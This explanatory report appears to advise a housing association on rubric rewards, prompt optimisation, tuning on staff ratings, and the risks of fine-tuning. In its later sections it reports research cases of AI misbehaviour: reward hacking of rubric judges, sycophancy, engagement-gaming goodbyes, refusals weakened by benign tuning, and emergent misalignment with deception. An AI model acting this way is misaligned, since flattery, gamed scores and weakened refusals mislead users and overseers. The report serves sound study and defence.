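A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted. An AI judge checks a response against each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the score for reinforcement learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their best version of this method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over asking a judge for a single overall score.

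One advantage of a rubric is partial credit. Suppose the model writes eight drafts for a difficult message, and each has a 10% chance of being acceptable. All eight will fail 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. When they do, a pass/fail judge gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from that message. A rubric can still rank a draft with the right deadline but the wrong tone above one that gets both wrong.

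*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the investment company Vanguard built a rubric from a small amount of expert time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the question's meaning, and checked the rubric's scores against expert grades before using them in training.

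| Training | Questions with an answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| None; search with the original question | 71.9% |
| Pass-or-fail score | 68.0% |
| Graded score without the rubric | 71.9% |
| Graded score with the rubric | 74.0% |

The model improved by about two points with the rubric and not at all without it. But at least 55% of the score came from an automatic check that relied on known answers, and a housing association has no list of known correct letters. The training and test questions also came from a public dataset unrelated to finance. Bansal and colleagues warn that the experts' blind spots can pass into the model, and they recommend revalidating the rubric when the subject or the experts change.

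A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without writing better responses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger judges review the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, all three rejected 15% to 21% throughout. Both training judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

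A stronger judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Using the rubric, the three judges preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

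The association could easily write a rubric like that. However, a rubric of "Apologises, names the next step, gives the date" would give full marks to a letter that did all three but also made an unauthorised offer of £50. The rubric needs explicit penalties for unauthorised promises, invented appointments and unnecessary length, and staff still need to read whole letters to find faults that nobody has listed.

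### What staff still have to do

Staff have to decide what the organisation wants when its criteria conflict. For example, one draft may explain the repair fully while another is short enough to read on a phone, and the rubric may ask for both qualities without ranking them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found that AI judges often pick a winner in such cases anyway. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, did so without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. A more capable judge can apply a priority more reliably, but the repairs manager has to state it first.

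Someone also has to decide whose judgement counts. Pan and colleagues analysed ratings in which people scored responses on several criteria and then chose an overall winner. When a person had scored one response at least as high on every criterion and higher on one, they chose the other response only 0.6% of the time. When other raters' average scores were used in place of that person's, the figure rose to 28.8%. A rubric based on the whole team's scores may therefore fail to reproduce the manager's decisions, even if the AI judge applies it perfectly.

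Staff also have to explain their objections, correct the unusual cases, review new drafts after each round of training, and rate the held-out test set. Using AI judges to decide whether a model is ready for use raises separate problems.

These tasks limit the savings. In the association's 14-week calendar, rating 1,600 drafts took 27 to 107 of the 165 to 275 staff hours. If a judge did three-quarters of that rating, the total would fall to about 145 to 195 hours, not counting the time to set up and check the judge. The saving in weeks could be larger, because a judge needs only an afternoon to rate drafts written for last year's messages.

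## Would written instructions work as well as tuning?

Instead of tuning the model, an organisation can include its staff's explanations in every prompt. This can match tuning with far fewer comments if staff can describe the organisation's standard. It works less well for styles that nobody can describe, with small models, or when there are millions of requests. The evidence is indirect because none of the main experiments tested both methods with the same staff corrections.

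### From a comment to a rule

Suppose a staff member rejects the £50 draft and writes, "We can't offer money. Only the complaints team can." The repairs manager could add a rule to the page of instructions: "Do not offer or hint at any payment. If the tenant asks for compensation, explain how to make a complaint." The manager could also add a good letter as an example. Once there are too many comments for one page, software can store them and add only the relevant ones to each prompt.

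One comment can have a large effect because the model already understands what a payment is, and the written rule applies to every letter from the next draft onwards. A corrected letter shows the rule applied to only one tenant, so training needs many such letters to separate the rule from everything else in them.

The manager can read the written rule, test it the same afternoon, and delete it if it causes trouble, but nobody can find and delete the part of a tuned model that learned to give wrong deadlines. Personal data is also easier to remove from written instructions, because someone only has to delete the sentence that contains it. Microsoft warns customers who tune its Copilot assistant that they must retrain the model if someone whose data they used makes a valid deletion request under data protection law.

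### Databricks' stored comments

Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes a product that uses a company's documents to answer questions and stores experts' comments on its answers. In one example, an expert objects that an answer doesn't work in PostgreSQL, the database system the company uses. When someone later asks about calculating dates, the software finds this comment, adds PostgreSQL to its search terms, and writes an answer that suits PostgreSQL. It should ignore the comment when asked about drawing charts.

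Databricks tested the product on questions about its own documentation. With 32 comments, the score for meeting the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on new questions, and the score for completeness rose by 12 percentage points. The first clear gains came with four comments.

These striking figures come from a test that suited the method. The researchers wrote the comments from a fixed list of expectations, and AI judges scored the answers against the same list. A repairs team's comments would be less complete, and its standard would change over time. The researchers also compared the method only with systems that had received no feedback, so the results don't show whether tuning would have done better.

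### GEPA: letting a model rewrite the prompt

Turning comments into rules by hand gets slow after a few dozen. Automatic prompt optimisation gives the rewriting to a model. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the method that most later work uses for comparison. It works as follows:

1. Split the examples into a set for learning and a set for choosing between prompts, and start with a simple prompt.
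2. Run the prompt on a few learning examples. Record the model's reasoning, its replies, their scores and any written feedback.
3. Have a model read this record, work out what went wrong, and rewrite the prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same few examples, test it on the whole choosing set and keep it.
5. Pick the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one example, favouring prompts that lead on many.
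6. When the budget runs out, use the prompt with the highest average score.

Step 5 stops the search from getting stuck on one prompt that did well early. On four tasks, always revising the top prompt raised the average score by 6 points, compared with 12 for the full method.

The resulting prompts can read like a colleague's advice. In one task that required two searches, the original instruction for the second search was one line long. GEPA's version was about a page long and included advice to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

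Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning that trained a LoRA add-on, using Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The average score over six tasks was 45.2 with the original prompt, 48.9 after reinforcement learning and 54.9 with GEPA. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 scored attempts per task and GEPA about 3,900. Reinforcement learning did better only on competition mathematics, where it scored 38% and GEPA scored 32%.

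These results don't mean that GEPA would beat SFT on corrected letters. The reinforcement learning had only scores to learn from, whereas GEPA also had written feedback. Software scored the attempts, and no repairs team could score 3,900 letters by hand. However, most of those attempts were used to choose between prompts, and the learning itself took between 79 and 737. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people's written explanations could guide the rewriting of prompts, and *PrefPO* (pairwise preference prompt optimisation, 2026) offers a way to use comparisons.

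### What the 2026 tests found

GEPA needs enough model calls to improve on its starting prompt. According to *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs limited to 250 calls ended with the five-word prompt they started with. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did.

Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test on office work in *Simplicity is Enough*. They work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and compared GEPA with their own method, ReAPO, in which an AI agent studies the failures and repeatedly revises a single prompt. GPT-5 did the tasks and rewrote the prompts.

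| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up insurance claims and advising on appeals | 57.3% | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Scheduling meetings | 44.0% | 70.0% | 85.9% |
| Answering product questions | 83.7% | 73.3% | 92.6% |
| Routing customer enquiries | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Better wording can produce very large gains without changing the weights. But GEPA made the product answers worse, and neither method improved the routing, where every change to the prompt disrupted the system's tool use. On the insurance task, an early ReAPO revision told the model to write its answer as plain text instead of submitting it through the proper tool. Later revisions kept that instruction, which lowered the score. A person reading the prompt could have found the instruction and removed it, but nobody can find a bad weight by reading the model's weights.

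Detailed feedback mattered most on unfamiliar work. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 Mini scheduling the meetings, accuracy was 51.4% with the original prompt. Accuracy rose to 71.1% when the optimiser could study individual failures, but fell to 36.1% when the optimiser saw only overall scores. An association that gave its optimiser only the monthly share of thumbs up might do equally badly.

Changing a prompt can also introduce mistakes that don't show in the overall score. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) counts the answers that a new prompt fixes and those it breaks. Giving the optimiser this information reduced the number of answers that changed, but didn't raise accuracy on new questions. After adding a rule about money, the association should therefore rerun old messages and check that the letters that were right before are still right.

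### Where instructions fall short

Some standards are easier to recognise than to describe. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate award-winning authors in up to 450 words. The models first worked from instructions and sample passages. The researchers then tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. In blind comparisons, 28 readers with graduate training in writing judged which passage was closer to the author's style.

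These readers chose the prompted model's passage over the human writer's about 29% of the time (odds ratio 0.16), and the tuned model's 74% of the time (odds ratio 8.16). Tuning the model and generating its passages cost a median of $81 per author.

This is the strongest evidence for tuning on matters of style, but tuning had far more material than prompting. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which describes the same kind of experiment, reports that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones follow instructions better. A group of 516 general readers saw no significant difference in style between the prompted passages and the human ones, and tenants who want to know when the engineer is coming are probably more like those readers.

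Ye and Benton also found that prompts fell short on work that is hard to define. They gave a GEPA-style optimiser hundreds to thousands of scores from the strong model that stood in for a human expert. For short stories by Qwen3-8B, the optimiser recovered none of the improvement from full training. For research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, it recovered 25%, whereas fine-tuning the grader on written critiques eventually recovered all of it.

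Qwen3-8B also gained almost ten points in the original GEPA experiments, so its size can't be the whole explanation. The GEPA tasks had strategies that someone could write down, such as searching for the wider region, but there may be no written instruction that reliably improves a small model's stories. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) gives the general principle that prompting searches among the things a model can already do, while fine-tuning changes what it can do.

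A prompt search has fewer useful behaviours to find in a small model. NVIDIA's small router reached 86% accuracy with prompt-tuning and 96% with fine-tuning. *p1* (2026) reports that the prompt optimiser GEPA barely changed a small model's score on varied mathematics problems.

A model is more likely to break a rule when it has many to follow. If it follows each rule 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, it will follow every rule in 82% of letters when ten rules apply (0.98¹⁰), and in 55% when thirty apply. Databricks calls a single huge prompt brittle, which is why its product retrieves only the relevant comments. Rules can also conflict. For example, "Never mention money" makes it hard to obey "Tell tenants about the complaints procedure."

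Even harmless sentences in the instructions can make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that would lower a model's score. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model wrote the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer. This was a deliberate search for the worst case, but a page of instructions that six people have edited for a year will also contain some odd combinations.

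### Cost per request

The model has to read the instructions again for every reply, so their cost grows with use:

cost = number of requests × tokens of instructions × price per token

A 1,500-token page of instructions, at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, would cost the association about $16 a year for its 10,400 messages. A firm with ten million messages a month would pay $15,000 a month for the same page. Tuning may let such a firm shorten the page, but rarely remove it.

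The larger saving comes from replacing a big model with a small tuned one. Intercom, which makes a customer-service assistant, had used GPT-4.1 to put customers' questions into a standard form before searching. In an interview, Intercom's Fergal Reid recalled that this step may have cost about $250,000 a month (Bronsdon, 2026, *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*). A tuned open-weight model with 14 billion parameters replaced GPT-4.1 and saved almost all of that.

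Reid also objects to writing a separate prompt for each customer, because changing one part of a prompt affects results elsewhere and the company can no longer improve all the versions together. That is a problem for a supplier with thousands of clients, but hardly for a single repairs team.

### Moving to another model

Instructions written for one model can be used with any other, but they may not work as well. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Dumitrescu and colleagues moved a fact-checking prompt from GPT-4.1 Mini to a newer Qwen model and raised the Qwen model's score from 36.9% to 53.5%.

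In two other studies, prompts transferred less well between models. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts worked best on the model they were made for, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with hand-written ones. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes a grammar-correction prompt written for Gemini that cut Qwen3-8B's score from 50.7 to 23.6, because the small model then missed most of the errors it should have corrected. Plain rules about deadlines and money probably transfer better than wording that software has optimised for one model. With either kind of prompt, the association has to rerun its tests after changing models.

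Tuning also changes which prompt works best. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) compared ways of combining prompt optimisation with weight training on a hard fact-checking task. Optimising the prompt once and then training the weights gave 18.7% accuracy, while repeatedly updating the prompt during training gave 22.9%. The jointly trained model's accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9% when it was given a prompt made for the untuned model. An organisation that tunes its model should therefore revise its instructions as well.

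### What organisations can buy

OpenAI now steers customers towards prompts. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never tuned a model, and from 2 July it also refused those that hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days. Its email to developers, quoted by Sawers, said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". A customer who posted the email on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that the company wanted to save money.

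The last tuned models won't run for long. A developer noted in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that SFT was available only for GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. OpenAI removes GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who trained one on the last permitted day, 6 January, could use it for about a week, unless OpenAI agreed to sell dedicated capacity. OpenAI announced the removal three months ahead, although its policy normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that after the removal, customers have no OpenAI base model on which to repeat their training.

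Other hosts retire models too. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reports that Microsoft's cloud service will drop the 29 models between 7 December and that date, and that only nine have a named replacement.

Microsoft still sells one form of tuning, Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning. A customer chooses a task, such as drafting documents, and supplies either approved documents or inputs paired with good outputs. Microsoft's software converts these into training data, trains a private model by SFT or reinforcement learning, and evaluates it against the customer's own rubric. In spring 2026, Microsoft's documentation described limited early access, with wider access planned for April. Microsoft recommends tuning for repetitive tasks with stable content and a particular style. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that staff give in Copilot go to Microsoft's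 product team, so they may not train the customer's own model.

Google and Amazon also still offered tuning in May, but open-weight models are the safest choice for an organisation that wants to keep a tuned model, because no supplier can withdraw a copy the organisation has already downloaded. The organisation then has to host the model or pay a company to do so. Databricks' product is generally available for organisations that would rather write comments than train a model.

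Whether an organisation chooses written instructions or tuning, its ratings, corrections and test set will stay useful for longer than any tuned weights. The association can use the same 500 letters to train a successor model, pick examples for a prompt, or check whether a new model needs tuning or examples.

### Which conditions favour each

Instructions work best when the model is capable and staff can write the standard down. They can do that for most of the association's requirements, such as the three-day deadline, the rule about money and the named next step. Instructions also let an organisation use the strongest closed models, many of which it can't tune.

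The case for tuning is strongest where an organisation has one stable task, very many requests and people who can retrain the model whenever its base changes. It is also strong where experts can recognise a good response but can't explain what makes it good, and where a small model has to run cheaply or on the organisation's own computers. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that monitors AI systems, described a similar pattern in Sawers' report, with a few firms that have specialist teams training more than ever while most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged.

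With 200 messages a week, the association belongs in the larger group. It should first write the page of instructions, test it on the held-out set, and sort the remaining failures. If the model keeps breaking a rule that the page clearly states, or staff keep rejecting letters but can't say why, the association has a reason to tune the model and can start with the corrections it already has.

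## What can tuning on staff ratings make worse?

A tuned model may write better repair letters and still be worse in ways that the share of thumbs up doesn't show. Some of these problems come from what staff approve, and others come from the training itself, even when every training letter is good.

### Approval is not quality

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward signal. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

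Most of OpenAI's tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so we can't tell from this episode how strong that effect was.

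Meta measured this more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), using the "love" reaction, a heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. They then tuned three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, and gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

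| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so in one reply after another. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain raised the share of replies that got a heart from 0.10% to 0.13%.

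The repairs team has less reason than these users to reward flattery, because staff judge drafts against a house standard, much like the trained annotators behind Meta's helpfulness score, and the drafts aren't addressed to them. But they may still reward a confident draft that they have no time to check.

Suppose the model has no information about whether a tenant's boiler is under warranty. Some drafts say that it is, which is right 60% of the time, and others promise to find out. Staff approve 75% of the cautious drafts. They approve every confident draft unless they look up the warranty and find that the claim is wrong. If they look up one claim in five, they approve 92% of the confident drafts (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6), so training favours confident drafts even though two in five are wrong. The ratings favour the cautious drafts only if staff look up more than 62.5% of the claims. These figures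 are invented, but the same thing can happen wherever checking a claim takes longer than approving it.

A "not checked" button would let staff send a letter without confirming its facts, and the organisation could then leave those letters out of training. Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding hearts only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness. Counting common phrases, promises and questions in drafts before and after tuning would also reveal a habit like Meta's goodbyes.

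Strange habits of that kind are unlikely at the association's scale. Meta's training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 prompts each, which gave the model far more opportunity to develop them than two passes through 1,000 ratings would. The risk grows if the association trains a reward model and uses it for long reinforcement learning, because the language model can over-optimise for the reward model's scores. Confident claims that nobody checked are a more likely problem, since SFT on approved drafts trains the model to copy whatever staff let through.

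### Losing abilities the letters never use

All of a model's abilities depend on the same weights. The loss on 500 repair letters measures only how well the model predicts those letters, so it does not penalise a change that slightly improves those predictions but damages the model's Polish. Researchers call this damage forgetting.

Tuning can severely weaken a model's general abilities. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 tuned models with the versions from before tuning and found that scores for general abilities had fallen by an average of 33.2 percentage points. They had tuned three of the models themselves to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals. These three recognised 98.8% of messages that had nothing to do with food before tuning, but only 22.6% afterwards, and one gave a carbohydrate count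 for "Hello, world!" The share of answers in the user's own language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. The association's model could similarly send a repair letter to a tenant who had asked about rent, or answer a Polish message in English.

The nutrition models had ten passes of full fine-tuning on 40,000 examples, or 400,000 examples counting repeats. The association's two passes through 500 letters come to 1,000, so it should expect much less damage. Some damage is still likely, particularly to replies that ought to look different from a standard repair letter.

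The learning rate greatly affects how much SFT harms a model's other abilities. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a model's instruction-following score fell from 73.9 to 54.4 after SFT on mathematics. At a quarter of the learning rate, the score fell only to 68.9, and mathematics improved almost as much. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think, and also finds that high learning rates can bring larger gains on the new task but substantial losses elsewhere.

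The source of the training text also affects how much the model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model forgets more the further its predictions on the new task move from the original model's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's low forgetting mainly to training on the model's own recent outputs. These findings favour using the model's approved or lightly corrected drafts over old letters from the association's files, which might be unlike anything the model would write.

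Evidence is mixed on whether LoRA preserves a model's general abilities better than full fine-tuning. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which describes tuning a model on Panasonic's technical reports, says earlier work shows that it does. But in one experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a small model tuned with LoRA learned less and forgot more.

The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing older material into the new training data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that a mixture with as little as 1% pretraining data stopped a model from forgetting its pretraining data. Few organisations have access to that data, but Marek and colleagues showed that a model can generate its own substitute. They tuned a Llama model with a billion weights to write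 a specialised hardware language, using this loss:

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × change in predictions on older text

The setting λ controls how heavily training penalises such changes. The penalty almost eliminated the fall in general-knowledge scores, whether the older text came from the model itself or from another developer's public pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on the other developer's text made forgetting worse than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn that text as well. The penalty can't fully protect a small model that has already been trained close to its capacity, because it has to overwrite something to learn anything new.

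For the association, 1% of 500 letters would be only five examples. It could collect about 50 messages of other kinds, such as rent enquiries and repair requests in other languages, have the original model answer them, and add the good answers to the training set. Switching off the LoRA add-on for rent enquiries would also help, but a repair request in Polish needs both the tuned behaviour and the older ability. Tang and colleagues handled such cases without further training by giving the tuned model's answer to the original model, which wrote the final reply. The share of answers in the user's language recovered to 73.7%, and most of the gain in nutrition estimates remained, but this method requires running two models for every message.

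### Stating facts without grounds

A correction with details missing from the prompt, such as an appointment from the engineer's diary, can teach the model to invent similar details.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) was an early controlled test of this. The researchers tuned a model to answer questions from memory and varied the share of training answers that contained facts new to it. The model learned these facts more slowly than those that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

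Later work offers two explanations. The first is imitation. According to research summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a tuned model answers an unfamiliar question the way its training examples answered unfamiliar questions. If those answers all gave a specific name or date, the model will give one too.

The other explanation is interference. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, and then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It made no such mistakes after learning the same thing about the meaningless label "Loc_fcfb42", so new facts seem to damage similar ones. Replay is a weaker remedy here. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), training on facts about new people quickly damaged what a model had learned about others,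 and mixing in the old facts only partly prevented this.

These experiments tested recall from memory, whereas the association's assistant looks up its policies. Training it on a few hundred letters probably won't damage its general knowledge much. It is more likely to start inventing details, since a few dozen corrections containing details that staff added from their own knowledge might be enough to teach it to do this.

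Software can find such details before training by listing every name, date, amount and phone number that appears in a reply but not in its prompt. The training set should also include some letters in which the writer promises to find out, so that the model has a good answer to imitate when information is missing. When the model didn't need to learn new facts, freezing some of its weights also reduced false statements in the 2026 study, without harming performance on the task.

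### Weaker refusals

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and tuning on harmless data can partly undo this training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the tuned model 330 requests that broke the developers' usage policies, and GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the replies the highest score for harmfulness. Adding 250 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the training data cut this share to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 had about the same effect, cutting it to 22.1%.

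In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked at a scale closer to the association's. They tuned seven chat models with LoRA on 1,600 harmless examples at a time, with three runs for each model and dataset. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

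| Training data | Runs with weakened refusals, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Alpaca: general instructions | 21 |
| Dolly: general instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca: programming instructions | 15 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 3 |
| MedQA: medical exam questions | 0 |

Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Full fine-tuning did more damage. After it, two models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

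The tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A simple classifier, fitted to each original model's internal activity at the end of a request, separated the two almost perfectly in every tuned version. The change appeared at the last token before the reply, where the activity for harmful requests had moved closer to that for harmless ones. A likely reason is that general instruction data consists almost entirely of requests followed by immediate compliance.

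Five hundred letters could be enough to weaken refusals somewhat. In one set of runs that weakened refusals, about 9 points of the eventual 22-point rise came within the first 200 examples. Repair letters have a fixed task and format, so they may be closer to the mathematics and medical data, which mostly did no harm. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics data weakened the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B, a model that kept refusing in Cao and colleagues' tests.

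Staff read every draft, which limits the damage. The refusals most likely to matter here are modest ones, such as when a tenant asks for a former neighbour's new address or how to override a boiler's safety cut-out. The training set should include a few dozen such messages with proper refusals. Staff shouldn't mark a correct refusal as bad because it is unhelpful. Even when all the marks are right, likelihood displacement can weaken refusals in training on DPO pairs. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, repeat runs with the same model and data differed by up to 26 points, so the association needs to test the exact version it will use. This test becomes much more important if tenants ever talk to the assistant directly.

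### When bad answers spread beyond the task

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore seems to depend on both the faults in the answers and the intentions those answers imply.

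Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found the same effect after tuning models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. They traced much of it to a pattern of internal activity they called a toxic persona. In their explanation, the model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, and training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate an unpleasant one.

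Three studies mixed good and bad examples to see how much bad data it takes to make a model worse. Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, as did Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data with bad medical answers added, and measured the models' honesty under pressure.

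| Study | Bad data | Share of bad data and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Misalignment at 25%; toxic persona more active at 5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Mild misalignment at 75%; toxic persona more active at 5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers on finance, health and law | Noticeable misalignment only above 75% |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical answers | At 1%, honesty score down 25% in one model and 8% in the other |

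The last two rows need particular caution. Ouyang and colleagues report in their results that 10% to 25% bad data made no significant difference, but warn elsewhere that it did serious harm. When Hu and colleagues ran a second test on one of the models, its rate of deception showed no steady trend. It was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

Low rates of misalignment are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports that 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unusual but harmless preferences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that results depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

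In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of the gain on the task.

An ordinary clerical mistake could put this much bad data in a training set. Suppose the association has 400 approved drafts and 100 corrections, and whoever exports them picks the column with the original drafts instead of the corrected letters. Then 100 of the 500 examples, or 20%, are rejected drafts labelled as good. If someone misreads the code for thumbs-down as thumbs-up, every example is bad. The faults would also be spread over many kinds of repair, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing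 Persona Subspace* (2026) found, in one model, that the same amount of bad data did more harm when it covered more topics.

Even so, the association is unlikely to see broad misalignment. Most of its rejected drafts contain wrong deadlines or unauthorised promises, which look like honest mistakes, and the main experiments used thousands of examples. The model would more likely just offer £50 more often. Drafts with dangerous advice about gas or electricity are closer to the bad health advice in the experiments, so they are worth checking separately before export.

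Reading a random sample of the finished training file catches most export mistakes. If 20% of the examples are bad, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.8²⁰). If 5% are bad, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Whoever checks the sample should see the examples exactly as the training software will, with the good and bad columns labelled, because swapped columns would make DPO favour the bad drafts.

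If a faulty model reaches staff, further training may help. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. With LoRA, the association can instead delete the faulty add-on, correct the training file and train again from the original model.

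## How can an organisation tell when outputs are fit for use?

Outputs are fit for use when their error rate is below a limit that the organisation has accepted for a stated task and amount of human checking. A draft that staff will read can safely have more faults than a letter that goes straight to a tenant, so a model may be fit for drafting letters but not for sending them unchecked.

### Setting the limit

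A single error rate would count a clumsy sentence the same as dangerous advice, so the association sets two limits.

| Fault | Examples | Limit in drafts that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Unauthorised offer of money; wrong deadline; no safety instructions for a gas leak | 1% |
| Minor | Clumsy sentence; too long; cold tone | 15% |

At 10,400 messages a year, a 1% rate means about 104 drafts with serious errors. If staff catch four in five, about 21 reach tenants. The model would need a serious error rate of 0.2% to get the same result without anyone reading the drafts.

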